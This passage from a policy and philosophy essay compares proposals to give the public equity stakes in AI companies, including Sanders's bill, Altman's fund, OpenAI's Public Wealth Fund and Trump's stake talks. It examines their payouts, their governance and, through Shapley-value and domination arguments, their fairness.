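The fund would also keep its half as the company grew. Whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. This would make selling stock an expensive way to raise money. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion, half of it owned by the fund and half by private shareholders. It sells $10 billion of new shares and uses the money to build a data centre worth $15 billion, which raises the company's value to $215 billion. The fund's half is now worth $107.5 billion, and the new investors have $10 billion. That leaves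 the original private shareholders with $97.5 billion, which is $2.5 billion less than they started with, even though the project made $5 billion.

In general, a project financed with new stock would have to be worth at least twice its cost for existing private owners to gain. Companies would therefore have good reason to borrow or use their profits instead, though a company that is still losing money has no profits to use.

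OpenAI would prefer a voluntary arrangement. Its April 2026 paper proposed a Public Wealth Fund and suggested that policymakers and AI companies "work together" on how to seed it, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would buy long-term assets across the economy, including shares in companies that make or use AI. The Decoder noted that OpenAI left the financing open. On 2 July, the Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported early talks about giving the government a 5% stake in OpenAI. Altman suggested that other AI companies follow OpenAI's example. A single gift of 5% would equal about two years of the tax he proposed in 2021.

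President Trump had encouraged the idea a month earlier, telling reporters on 5 June that making the public partners in the AI revolution "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026). Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had not said how much of the companies it wanted or what it would do with the shares. Industry sources guessed at a stake of 1% to 5%, according to another Fortune article (2026).

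### Who votes the shares

Sanders's bill would transfer votes and board seats along with the money. A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would vote all the fund's shares and use them to elect as many of its own representatives as possible to each company's board. The representatives would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency. Shareholders could not sue them for pursuing these goals at the expense of the company's profits.

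With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority of shareholders, and it could pass measures with very little outside support. The builders would lose control, so the bill does not create a hybrid scheme.

The effect on OpenAI and Anthropic could go further, because the fund would have to receive the same proportion of every class of stock. Read literally, this rule would require Anthropic to issue a second Class F share, to match the one that gives its founders 50.1% of the general vote, and to double the Class T stock that lets its trust elect most of the board. OpenAI would have to double the Class N shares that its foundation uses to appoint directors. The commission would hold half of each class, so neither the trust nor the foundation could outvote it.

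The president would nominate the seven commissioners from lists supplied by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. They could not own shares in the companies, and they could not work for any of them for five years after leaving the commission. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

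Maximising the dividend is not one of the commission's goals. If it voted to delay a model because of a danger to the public, the share price would probably fall, and so would the payments. Sanders accepts that trade-off because he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. But people who had come to rely on the money might object to the delay.

The other designs leave the builders in charge. Altman did not discuss votes in his essay, but citizens would receive some of the American Equity Fund's shares in their own accounts, so any votes would presumably be scattered among 250 million adults. OpenAI has not specified who would manage its Public Wealth Fund or vote its shares. Even a fund that voted a 5% stake in OpenAI could not control the company, because the foundation would still appoint the directors.

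### What it pays, and to whom

Under the Sanders bill, up to 5% of the fund's average market value would be available each year, minus running costs. The bill only authorizes this spending, so Congress would still have to pass a separate law, called an appropriation, to release the money. Congress could divide it however it liked between direct payments and services such as health care, education and housing, and nobody would have a legal right to a particular amount. Sanders's Senate office estimated that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, but that assumes Congress would spend all of the money on direct payments.

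Altman's fund would pay every citizen over 18 annually in dollars and shares. He estimated that each person would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. The figure is easy to reconstruct. American companies were worth about $50 trillion in 2021, and privately held land about $30 trillion. Altman assumed that both would double in ten years and that the tax would then reduce their value by 15%, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. More than a third of the money would come from land, and most of the companies in the calculation have little to do with building AI.

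Altman also wanted to bar people from selling or borrowing against their future payments, since otherwise some would soon trade away their share of the country's wealth. A constitutional amendment would limit the tax rate so that voters could not keep raising it to pay themselves more.

Trump's advisers disagree about what to do with any shares the government gets. According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares towards Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for Americans under 18. At OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion. Divided equally among Trump Accounts, that would give each of the country's roughly 73 million children about $860 once and their parents nothing.

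| | How shares enter | Who votes them | Yearly payment | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American Equity Fund (2021)** | Tax of 2.5% a year on large companies, plus a cash tax on land | Unspecified | The year's receipts, in dollars and shares | Citizens over 18 |
| **OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (April 2026)** | Left open; companies might help seed it | Unspecified | Unspecified part of the returns | Every citizen |
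| **Trump's public stakes (June 2026)** | Negotiation with companies | Unspecified | Unspecified | The American public, or children through Trump Accounts |
| **Sanders's bill (June 2026)** | One-time tax of half the stock, plus half of later issues | A federal commission | Up to 5% of the fund's value, if Congress agrees | The American people, through payments or services |

The plans differ on who counts as "everyone". Altman's version leaves out children and foreign residents, and a plan built on Trump Accounts leaves out adults. Sanders's bill refers both to "the American people" and to every man, woman and child in the United States, so Congress would have to decide whether non-citizen immigrants should get a cheque.

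### Dividing $7 trillion

Sanders's office estimated that a half stake in the companies covered by the bill would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 prices. A fund can keep paying indefinitely if it pays out less than it earns, so an annual payout of 4% is a more cautious assumption than the bill's 5%. That would be $280 billion a year, or about $820 for each of the roughly 342 million people in the United States. Split among all 8.3 billion people in the world, it would be about $34 each.

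| Fund | Paid out each year | Per US resident | Per person on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 trillion, paying 5% | $350 billion | $1,020 | $42 |
| $7 trillion, paying 4% | $280 billion | $820 | $34 |
| 5% of the same companies instead of 50%, paying 4% | $28 billion | $82 | $3.40 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone, paying 4% | $2.5 billion | $7.30 | $0.30 |

The two right-hand columns always differ by a factor of about 24 because Americans are about 4% of the world's population. Paying everyone on Earth the American figure of $820 would take a fund of about $170 trillion, far more than the world produces in a year.

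The bill would pay only people in the United States, which fits poorly with its argument that AI's wealth "must benefit humanity" because humanity's knowledge went into it. If that is why the public deserves a share, a Kenyan novelist whose books ended up in the training data has as good a claim as an American one. The argument that everyone has an equal claim also gives no obvious reason to stop at a border. A better defence of the national limit is that Congress can tax American companies and is accountable to American voters, who would have to support the scheme year after year.

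The global payment of $34 would equal at least eleven days' income for people in extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day. If the fund reserved a tenth of its $280 billion for people outside the United States, the American payment would fall only from $820 to about $737, but everyone else would get only around $3.50.

OpenAI's April paper has the same gap. It stressed that the solutions must "ultimately be global", The Decoder reports, but proposed a fund for citizens of one country. Countries without large AI companies have nothing comparable to tax. They could buy AI shares with their own money, though existing efforts are small and have other aims. Britain's new sovereign AI venture fund has £500 million, about £7 for each resident, and is meant to support domestic start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI, according to the Congressional Research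 Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

### Finding the cash

A fund can hold $7 trillion in shares and have almost no cash to pay out. Shares produce cash when the company pays dividends or the owner sells them, and fast-growing AI companies tend to spend their money on computers instead of dividends. Sanders's bill would prohibit any payment that required the fund to sell its shares.

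If the fund relied entirely on company dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for it to receive $350 billion, because private shareholders own the other half of the shares. The $700 billion payout would exceed all AI investment in the United States in 2026, which the Congressional Research Service puts at close to $600 billion. The commission could use its votes to push for large dividends, but this would leave the companies less money for new data centres and perhaps for safety research.

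The bill does not seem to forbid the commission from selling shares voluntarily, but each sale would reduce its voting power. Selling hundreds of billions of dollars' worth every year could also push down the price of the remaining shares. The government could instead borrow against the fund, but taxpayers would owe interest on the loans.

A public fund's shares can rise in value without giving it any cash to pay out. The US government, for example, acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and the shares have since risen almost 400%, according to Patterson and Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Mallaby asked what taxpayers had gained, since the government isn't going to sell.

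Altman's plan partly avoids this, because the land tax brings in dollars and people who receive shares can decide for themselves whether to sell. OpenAI's fund could also pay people more easily than one that held only AI shares, because it could own established companies with steady dividends.

### A government that profits from companies it regulates

A government that owns part of an AI company earns more when the company does well, so it may hesitate to fine the company, delay a dangerous model or let a new competitor in. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warned that Sanders's plan would give the government major control of the companies and incentives to make sure they never failed.

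Mallaby described a New York Times report that Lutnick had called other technology leaders and asked them to consider Intel the next time they needed chips. Mallaby suspects that OpenAI is offering shares in the hope of similar treatment, because investors would find the company more attractive if the government in effect became its chief salesperson. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

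Sanders's bill bans using the fund to rescue a failing company. The ban is useful, but it covers only the fund's own money, and Congress could still pay for a bailout some other way. A better reply is that the federal government already has this conflict of interest. It takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it gains when companies prosper, and it regulates them anyway. A dividend would make that interest more personal, because millions of voters would notice if their cheques shrank. Altman saw this as an advantage, since people who own part of the economy want it to do well. He conceded that strong political leadership would have to balance the desire for higher share prices against things like human rights and the environment.

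The objection is strongest against small voluntary gifts. OpenAI would be buying a lot of political goodwill for about $7 per American per year. Fortune (2026) reported that Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace dismissed the company's April paper as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". OpenAI could answer this by also supporting strict regulation, which would show good faith more convincingly than the shares.

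### Politics in the boardroom

The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, expects government directors to pursue political agendas in ways that hurt customers and shareholders. Other directors might go along with them for fear of retaliation. Suppliers might care more about their relationship with the White House than about having the best product. Established companies could also use their connection with the government to lobby for rules that keep newcomers out.

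Sanders would answer that the bill's purpose is to give the public influence over the companies. Executives and investors already make decisions that affect everyone, and the commissioners would at least be publicly appointed and subject to disclosure rules. This is a good argument for some public control, but a shareholder commission may not be the best kind. A safety regulator could stop a dangerous release without taking a position on who should run the company.

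The commission would also be the largest shareholder in nearly all the competing AI companies. American competition law generally prohibits one person from serving as a director of two rivals, because that person could weaken competition between them. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating how rivals compete, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the government's directors have the same instructions. Large investment funds already own shares in many competing companies, but they do not usually appoint directors.

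The ban on coordination might work against Sanders's aims. A company that slows down for safety may lose customers to a less careful rival, so an effective slowdown would probably have to cover several companies at once. If the commission voted for the same delay at OpenAI and Anthropic, either company's other shareholders could argue that the commission was coordinating competitors.

The fund also needs safeguards to stop politicians from using the shares to reward their friends. Patterson and Mallaby cite 30 announced government investments worth $26.7 billion, spread across several departments and not covered by any single law. Mallaby worried about deals that might help the president's family or allies. Sanders's bill has detailed rules against conflicts of interest, while a gift negotiated privately with the White House might have none. But even a scrupulous commission could not stop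 Congress from directing the fund's income towards favoured constituencies.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that opponents of government stakes overlook the "civic dividends" of those stakes. People who own part of an industry may take more interest in how it behaves. That seems more likely if a scheme lets them influence the companies than if it only sends them money.

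### What if AI shares fall?

The Congressional Research Service warns that enthusiasm for a new technology has often led to overinvestment and then a crash, as it did with canals, railways and the early internet. Eight large technology companies make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of big American companies. A fund that held only AI shares would concentrate the risk even more than the index does.

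The public would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in value. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses instead of the federal government, which is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. But if a $7 trillion fund lost half its value, a payment of $820 would drop to $410, quite possibly during a recession. Alaska's oil dividend, which the bill cites as a model, fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

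The risk looks different if the dividend is meant to protect people who lose their jobs to AI, because it would then work a bit like insurance. If AI replaces a lot of workers and its makers keep the profits, the shares should be valuable just when people need the money. If AI disappoints, the payments will be small, but more people will still have wages.

The scheme would fail if AI replaced workers while competition drove down the price of AI. Customers would get most of the benefit through cheaper goods, and AI companies would earn too little for the fund to pay out much. OpenAI's plan to invest in companies that use AI as well as those that make it would help, because the companies using it might earn some of the profits. A fund spread across the whole stock market would be safer still, but it would be much harder to use AI to justify taking half of every American company.

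### Would ordinary taxes do the job?

*Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) argues that AI companies are very different from the industries behind most sovereign wealth funds, and that governments can use existing tools instead. Congress could raise taxes on corporate profits or capital gains and pay everyone a dividend from the proceeds. The tax authorities already exist, and the government would not have to decide how to vote as a shareholder in companies such as OpenAI.

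The case for shares is strongest when a company is valuable but unprofitable. A tax on profits would collect nothing from such a company, perhaps for many years, while shares would immediately give the public a claim on its future profits. Companies would also find it harder to avoid giving up shares than to avoid a profits tax, for the reasons Altman gave. But shares have less of an advantage if the public wants cash now, because a company without profits is unlikely to pay dividends. The fund would then have to sell shares to investors, and the government could instead have raised money by taxing those investors' gains.

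A dividend of $280 billion a year is more than half of what the federal corporate income tax has raised in recent years. Raising that much through taxes instead would require a big increase, and shareholders would bear much of the cost, as they would under Sanders's bill.

A future Congress could repeal a tax or refuse to release money from a share fund. The advantage of the fund is that it would still have its shares, unless someone had sold them, so a later Congress could resume the payments. A government that had spent its tax revenue would have nothing left to pay out.

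### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. This makes a hearing on public ownership more likely, but the existing proposals are not close to becoming law.

Sanders's bill, S. 4825, went to a Senate committee in June, according to BillTrack50. It had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so Sanders will have to reintroduce it in January if it has not passed by then. A Democratic majority could bring it to a vote, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Trump likes the idea of public stakes, though he has not endorsed taking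 half of each company or voting power in it. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might also challenge the law as unconstitutional, presumably by arguing that the government was taking private property without paying for it.

Trump's plan remains vague, and as of July the Congressional Research Service had found no public details of his discussions with AI companies. The elections leave him free to keep negotiating, but Fortune reported that his administration would probably need permission from Congress to hold shares in private companies, unless it used an existing or new government-affiliated body. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the Intel stake make a similar argument about Congress's permission. Patterson also mentioned a House bill that would create a legal framework for the government's existing investments, which could make it easier to accept OpenAI's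 5%.

OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund has not gone beyond a policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory." The company offered research grants of up to $100,000 to people who wanted to develop the ideas, and it had received more than 400 responses by June. Altman's American Equity Fund is more generous on paper, with shares from every large company and a payment of $13,500, but he presented it as a conversation starter.

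## Can one arrangement respect both contribution and equal claims?

Theories of desert, which concern what people are owed for what they have done, usually treat contribution as a reason for higher income, while theories of democracy usually treat equality as a reason to give everyone a vote. Hybrid schemes do the reverse, giving control to contributors and promising income to everyone.

The philosopher Thomas Mulligan holds that people deserve rewards from an enterprise in proportion to what they contribute. Behrle denies in *Desert and Economic Interdependence* that this can justify large differences in pay, but accepts that the idea is very popular outside philosophy. The idea is about pay, though. A nurse who does twice as much work as a colleague may deserve twice the wages, but hardly anyone thinks she should have two votes in an election. The usual argument for equal votes is that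 a law binds everyone under it, whatever they have produced.

Taken together, these views suggest paying AI's builders well and letting the public decide what they may build. A hybrid scheme therefore needs some other reason to give builders control. (The reversal is also lopsided, because contributors keep most of the income as well.)

Senator Sanders argues for public control of AI on the grounds that it is built on people's books, songs, journalism and computer code, The Washington Times (2026) reports. A founder who says "we built it, so we decide" is making the same kind of argument. The democratic case for a vote would apply equally to people who had never written anything, because it doesn't depend on contribution.

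### Reasons to give builders control

Competence is one defence of builders' control, but it only supports control that they can lose. The people who trained a model know more about it than voters do, much as a pilot knows more about flying than the passengers. But an airline can dismiss a pilot who flies badly, whereas Anthropic's founders keep their controlling vote however badly they perform. Knowing how to train a model is also different from knowing how much risk other people should have to bear.

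Safety is a better argument for leaving control with a few people, but builders face competition. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its business will lose to competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI). On the same reading, the company will host embedded evaluators on its own but wants the whole industry to take any further steps to pace development. Builders can be sincere about safety and still feel unable to slow down while rivals continue. If so, safety is a reason to give control to someone who loses nothing by waiting, such as a trustee or a regulator.

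The need for capital is a reason to give investors income. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public and still had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. The trust's power over the board had not deterred those investors, and the founders' majority vote did not deter the buyers in November. Investors evidently care more about returns than about control. Founders may be different, since some people would never start a company that others could take from them. Getting AI built would then require giving founders some control, but that would justify only as much control as they would have insisted on.

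Competence and safety support control with a duty to other people, and none of the three arguments supports control as a reward for contributing. If builders deserve a reward, it should be money. Behrle points out that everyone can receive all the praise they deserve, but a dollar paid to one person is not available to anyone else. So builders who deserve more and a public with an equal claim compete for the same income.

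### A game with three players

Game theorists study this kind of problem by writing down how much each possible group could make without the others. Suppose a builder and an investor can make 60 together. If the public joins them, for example by supplying data and customers, the three make 90 together. Every other group makes nothing, because the builder needs the investor's money and the investor has nothing to invest in without the builder.

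The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives each party its average marginal contribution. A party's marginal contribution is the value it adds when the parties join one at a time, and the average covers every possible order of joining.

| Order of arrival | Builder adds | Investor adds | Public adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder, investor, public | 0 | 60 | 30 |
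| Investor, builder, public | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Builder, public, investor | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Public, builder, investor | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Investor, public, builder | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Public, investor, builder | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **40** | **40** | **10** |

A quicker calculation gives the same result. The builder and investor split the 60 they can make by themselves, so each gets 30. The other 30 needs all three parties, so each gets 10 of it.

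An equal split would give every party 30. The public would get three times its Shapley share, and the other two would each lose a quarter of theirs.

### Mixing the two rules

The egalitarian Shapley value is a weighted average of the Shapley value and the equal split. Joosten introduced it in 1996, and van den Brink, Funaki and Ju (2013), in *Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism*, worked out which principles lead to it. If *w* is the weight on equality, the public gets

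10(1 − *w*) + 30*w* = 10 + 20*w*,

and the builder and investor get 40 − 10*w* each. With half the weight on equality, the shares are 35, 35 and 20.

The rule is the same as a flat tax that pays for a universal dividend. A 50% tax on the Shapley shares of 40, 40 and 10 raises 45. Each party gets 15 of that back, so they end up with 35, 35 and 20. The weight on equality is the tax rate, and the contribution claim applies to what is left after the tax.

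Plenty of other compromises are possible. One could pay everyone a fixed minimum, for instance, and divide the rest by contribution. van den Brink and colleagues proved that the egalitarian Shapley values, with weights from 0 to 100%, are the only rules that satisfy all of these principles:

- The shares add up to exactly what the group made.
- Only a party's role in the game matters. If two parties swap roles, they swap shares.
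- Dividing two projects separately gives each party the same total as dividing them together, and doubling a project doubles every share.
- A party's share never falls if the total to be divided has not fallen and the party adds at least as much as before to every group.

The last principle allows for equality because it takes the total into account. A stricter version would protect a party's share whenever its own contributions did not fall, regardless of the total. Of these rules, only the Shapley value satisfies the stricter version. Van den Brink and colleagues consider that version very demanding because it would apply even if the group went from sharing a gain of 100 to covering a loss of 100.

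The rules also differ in how they treat someone who adds nothing to any group. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that only the pure Shapley value always pays such a person nothing. In *Null player neutrality in TU-games*, Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) observe that this principle would justify excluding unemployed people from any share of national income. It also conflicts with John Rawls's view, as they describe it, that the claims of the worst-off should not depend on what they produce. A rule that gives equality any positive weight still pays the dividend to a person who contributed nothing.

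The four principles do not determine the weight. Van den Brink and colleagues also designed a bargaining procedure in which the parties bid for the right to make an offer. They found that the result is more equal when the talks are more likely to break down. Van den Brink and Funaki (2025), in *Combining the Shapley value and the equal division solution*, survey further results of both kinds. But somebody has to set the chance of a breakdown in a bargaining procedure, so how much equality to have is still a moral and political decision.

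### When would the others leave?

A division can be fair and still fail because some of the parties would do better without the rest. The core is the set of divisions that no group would want to leave. In this game, the builder and investor can make 60 by themselves, so they must get at least 60 between them, which leaves at most 30 for the public. All the mixtures of contribution and equality are in the core, though the equal split only just qualifies because it gives the builder and investor exactly 60.

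Now suppose the builder and investor can make 85 without the public. The public's share is then stable only up to 5. Its Shapley share drops to about 1.7, but the half-and-half mixture would give it about 15.8. The other two would get only 74.2, so they would leave and make 85 on their own. The largest weight on equality that would keep them from leaving is about 12%.

The core is a test of bargaining power, and it allows some very unfair divisions. One gives the public nothing. Another gives the builder all 90 and the investor nothing, because the investor can't make anything alone and has no better partner. The parties could keep to a stable division without being forced, which matters a lot if a company is giving its shares away voluntarily. If a law compels the company to share, the public can get more than the core allows, provided the company can't escape the law by moving abroad.

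### Sen's objection

The calculation assumes that there is a fact about how much each party contributed. In 1982 the economist Amartya Sen attacked that assumption in a review of a book by Peter Bauer, who saw nothing obviously unjust in higher incomes for people who produce more. Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014) quotes the central passage. Sen argued that when production is interdependent, as it nearly always is, there is no fact about who produced how much. Economists can calculate a marginal product, the amount that one more worker or machine adds to output. This helps decide where to put the next worker, but it doesn't show how much of the existing output each worker or machine produced.

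The three-player game shows the difficulty. Output falls by 90 if the builder drops out at the end, by 90 if the investor does instead, and by 30 if the public does. These marginal contributions add up to 210, but there is only 90 to divide.

The Shapley value avoids this problem by averaging each party's contribution over all the orders of arrival, so the shares always add up to the total output. *Individual contribution and just compensation* (2009) gives a stronger reason for using it. The Shapley value is the only rule under which a party's share depends only on its own contributions, parties in the same position get the same share, and the whole output is shared out. Joint production therefore has a unique division by contribution for anyone who accepts those conditions.

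Sen could accept the theorem and still object, because showing that 40, 40 and 10 is the only division that fits a certain idea of fairness doesn't show that the builder really made 40 of the 90. In a reply to Bauer in The New York Review of Books, he also insisted on the difference between being productive and owning productive resources, which the Shapley value doesn't account for. Behrle quotes an example from Mulligan with two equally skilled workers and a capitalist who owns some tools. With the tools, one worker makes $10 of goods and a second adds $7. Without the tools, nobody makes anything. The capitalist's Shapley share is $9 of the $17 and each worker's is $4, whether the capitalist invented the tools or inherited them.

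The same complaint applies to the investor's 40 in the AI game. An investor may still have a right to the money because the company promised it in a contract, but that doesn't mean the investor deserves it.

### What people only do together

Behrle thinks Sen's objection fails because, even if nobody can point to the chair a particular worker made, one can still measure how many fewer chairs there would be without that worker. Behrle's own objection is that the size of this difference depends mostly on other people.

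In Behrle's main example, a hundred workers build a magical house that multiplies whatever they put inside by a hundred. Each worker brings a little of the mud and thatch, and the house would have been built without any one person's share. Then 99 of them put in a bushel of wheat each, and the last puts in ten. The house turns their 109 bushels into 10,900. Measured by the difference each person makes, the last worker deserves 1,000 bushels and the others deserve 100 each. Behrle finds that too unequal, because all hundred workers built the house and this measure gives none of them credit for building it.

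Training data is a lot like the mud and thatch. An AI company could leave out any single novel and its model would hardly change, but leaving out everyone's writing would ruin it. To see how much this matters, replace the public in the game with 100 writers, who still add 30 in total. Their combined Shapley share depends on how they add it:

- If each writer adds 0.3 independently of the rest, together they get 10, as before.
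- If the 30 appears only when all 100 take part, together they get about 29.4.
- If any one writer is enough to add the whole 30, together they get less than 0.01. A writer then earns credit only by being the first writer to arrive after both the builder and the investor, with no other writer there before them.

The company gets the same data and makes the same 90 each time. A contribution claim on behalf of millions of writers could therefore be worth nearly a third of the total or almost nothing, depending on how easily one writer could replace another.

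Behrle also questions applying the Shapley value to a whole economy. The method requires asking what an investment bank's analyst would add as the first person to arrive, but the analyst's job wouldn't exist in an economy of one person. Neither would an AI engineer's. So it is hard to say what the builder and investor could make "without the public", and each party's share depends heavily on the answer.

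| Builder and investor make alone | Public's Shapley share | Public's share at half weight | Most the public can get in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| 60 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 85 | 1.7 | 15.8 | 5 |

If the builder and investor could make nothing without the public, contribution and equality would both recommend 30 each. Sanders's list of books and songs suggests they could make close to nothing, because it covers everything that went into AI. But the companies have already trained their models on that work, and the public can't take it back, so from now on the companies may be able to earn closer to 85 without the public's further help. The public's claim therefore looks much weaker if it rests on what the public could still withhold rather than on what it has already contributed.

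When Bauer asked Sen how he would treat joint production, Sen replied that it becomes a central moral problem only for people who base income on production. Somebody who relies on the equal claim alone doesn't need to work out how much each person contributed. But they would have no answer for an engineer who worked harder than everyone else and wants to know why she should get the same.

### What weight do real schemes put on equality?

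The formula also works in reverse, giving the weight on equality that would produce a particular stake. In the game, Anthropic's 5%, OpenAI's 26% and the 50% in Sanders's bill would be 4.5, 23.4 and 45 out of 90.

The weight depends on what counts as an equal split. If the public is one party out of three, its equal share is 30. If every person counts the same, its equal share is almost all of the 90, because the world has 8.3 billion people and only a few thousand builders and large investors. The table uses the original game, with the public's Shapley share at 10.

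| Stake | Public's amount out of 90 | Weight on equality, public as one party | Weight on equality, counting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic's fund) | 4.5 | −28% | −7% |
| 26% (OpenAI's foundation) | 23.4 | 67% | 17% |
| 50% (Sanders's bill) | 45 | 175% | 44% |

A negative weight means that the public gets less than its contribution alone would justify. If the same rule applied to everyone, people who had contributed nothing would have to pay. With a weight above 100%, people would receive less the more they contributed. The four principles rule out both, although Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues show that such weights become possible if the last principle is replaced with a weaker one about non-contributors. So if the public counts as a single party, only OpenAI's 26% is a compromise between contribution and equality, because Anthropic's 5% is too small and Sanders's 50% is too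 large.

These figures are very rough. If the builder and investor could make 85 alone, the weight for Anthropic's fund in the middle column would change from −28% to +10%. Taxes make an even bigger difference. The US government takes 21% of corporate profits, and 5% of the remainder brings the public's total to about 25%, which implies a weight of 62%. This applies only if "the public" means Americans. Customers also gain whenever a product is worth more to them than it costs, but a list of shareholders doesn't include that gain.

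Nobody used this formula to choose the percentages, either. OpenAI's nonprofit founded the company and gave up its claim on all profits above the caps, so its 26% could be entirely a payment for what it contributed, with no weight on equality. The stakes also don't satisfy the equal claim, because none of them guarantees everyone the same payment. Sanders's bill would transfer votes as well as money, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026), but the formula doesn't include votes.

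The core explains better than the weights why the stakes differ so much. Anthropic's 4.5 is small enough to be stable even if the builder and investor can make 85 alone, roughly as one would expect of a voluntary gift. Sanders's 45 is more than the public could hold out for even if the builder and investor can make only 60 alone, so it would take a law.

OpenAI's 23.4 would be stable at 60 but not at 85. The nonprofit was in an unusually strong position because it controlled the company and investors needed its agreement to remove their caps. Investors and staff could have started again elsewhere, as most of the staff threatened to do in 2023, but without the models. The nonprofit's control rights therefore helped it get a larger share of the income than a group with only a claim on the profits could have expected.

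## Is a share of the money enough without a share of control?

OpenAI's nonprofit secured a large share of the company's income partly because it had control to bargain with. Suppose the public could get the money without the control, through a reliable yearly payment from a fund whose shares carry no votes. Several philosophers argue that people would still lack something they are owed. Others reply that nobody is owed a share of power, and that power should go to whoever will use it best or has fairly acquired it.

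### Relying on goodwill

*Domination and Subordination*, by the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), describes domination as being subject to someone who can interfere in your choices more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it, or threatening to do any of these. Pettit gives the example of an employer who has the power to sack anyone who speaks out about politics but never uses it. The employees can say what they like only because the employer lets them. Kind treatment doesn't end the domination, because the employer could change their mind tomorrow. The idea comes from ancient Rome, where a slave was unfree however much the master let them do.

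Pettit is mainly concerned with power over basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. His "eyeball test" is that people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies the idea to technology companies. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window in case targeted adverts give away the surprise. He has changed his behaviour because of what an advertising system might do, even though nobody has interfered with him. This is more an inconvenience than a loss of liberty, but Hamilton's political example is more worrying. The people who run large platforms can influence elections, and governments struggle to hold them to account because the companies work across borders and change their products faster than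 regulators can respond.

A dividend would protect people against some kinds of domination. Pettit wants the state to support people whose skills a new technology has made redundant, partly so that nobody can exploit their desperation to push them into a bad contract. A worker with a secure income can turn down a bullying employer. But someone who lives on payments that a company's directors can stop at any time depends on their goodwill to pay the rent. On this view, a legal right to $500 a year could do more for a person's freedom than $1,000 that the board could withhold.

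The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is subordination, or ranking below another person. Pettit argues that on this view, goodwill could be enough. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald sincerely regretted that power and never used it, Nora would no longer be subordinate in Kolodny's sense, but she would still be dominated in Pettit's. AI founders who promise to use their power well are asking the public to accept something like Nora's position. Even if Kolodny is right, the founders' goodwill may not last, because control of a company eventually passes to other people.

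### Who owns the machines

John Rawls, the best-known political philosopher of the 20th century, rejected what he called welfare-state capitalism. Such a society may guarantee everyone a decent minimum income, but a small class owns nearly all the productive assets. Rawls thought this class would control the economy and, indirectly, much of politics. He preferred a property-owning democracy, which spreads capital and education widely from the start instead of topping up low incomes afterwards. People would then deal with one another as equals, and nobody would be an object of charity. (He also accepted a form of socialism with competitive markets and free elections, and thought the choice between them depended on a country's history.)

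Rawls's argument rules out a small group having lasting control over an economy that everybody else depends on. It doesn't automatically give people a vote on AI companies' decisions, because he considered neither privately owning the means of production nor helping to run them a basic right.

Advanced AI could make ownership matter even more. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that once software can do most kinds of work, production will be limited by physical capital such as computers and robots, and the owners of that capital would gradually receive nearly all income. If so, the education and skills in Rawls's plan would earn people very little, and only policies aimed at capital would reduce inequality. The paper recommends universal basic capital, which gives everyone assets, and a universal basic income funded by taxes on capital. Both could reduce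 income inequality, but only basic capital changes who owns the machines, which was Rawls's concern.

Non-voting shares fall in between. If every person on Earth received an equal number of Anthropic's Class N shares, wealth would be spread much more widely, but the same people would control the company. Even voting shares would not change that much, because the founders have 50.1% of the general vote. A hybrid scheme can therefore look much like a property-owning democracy without dispersing economic power as Rawls wanted.

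### Equality between people

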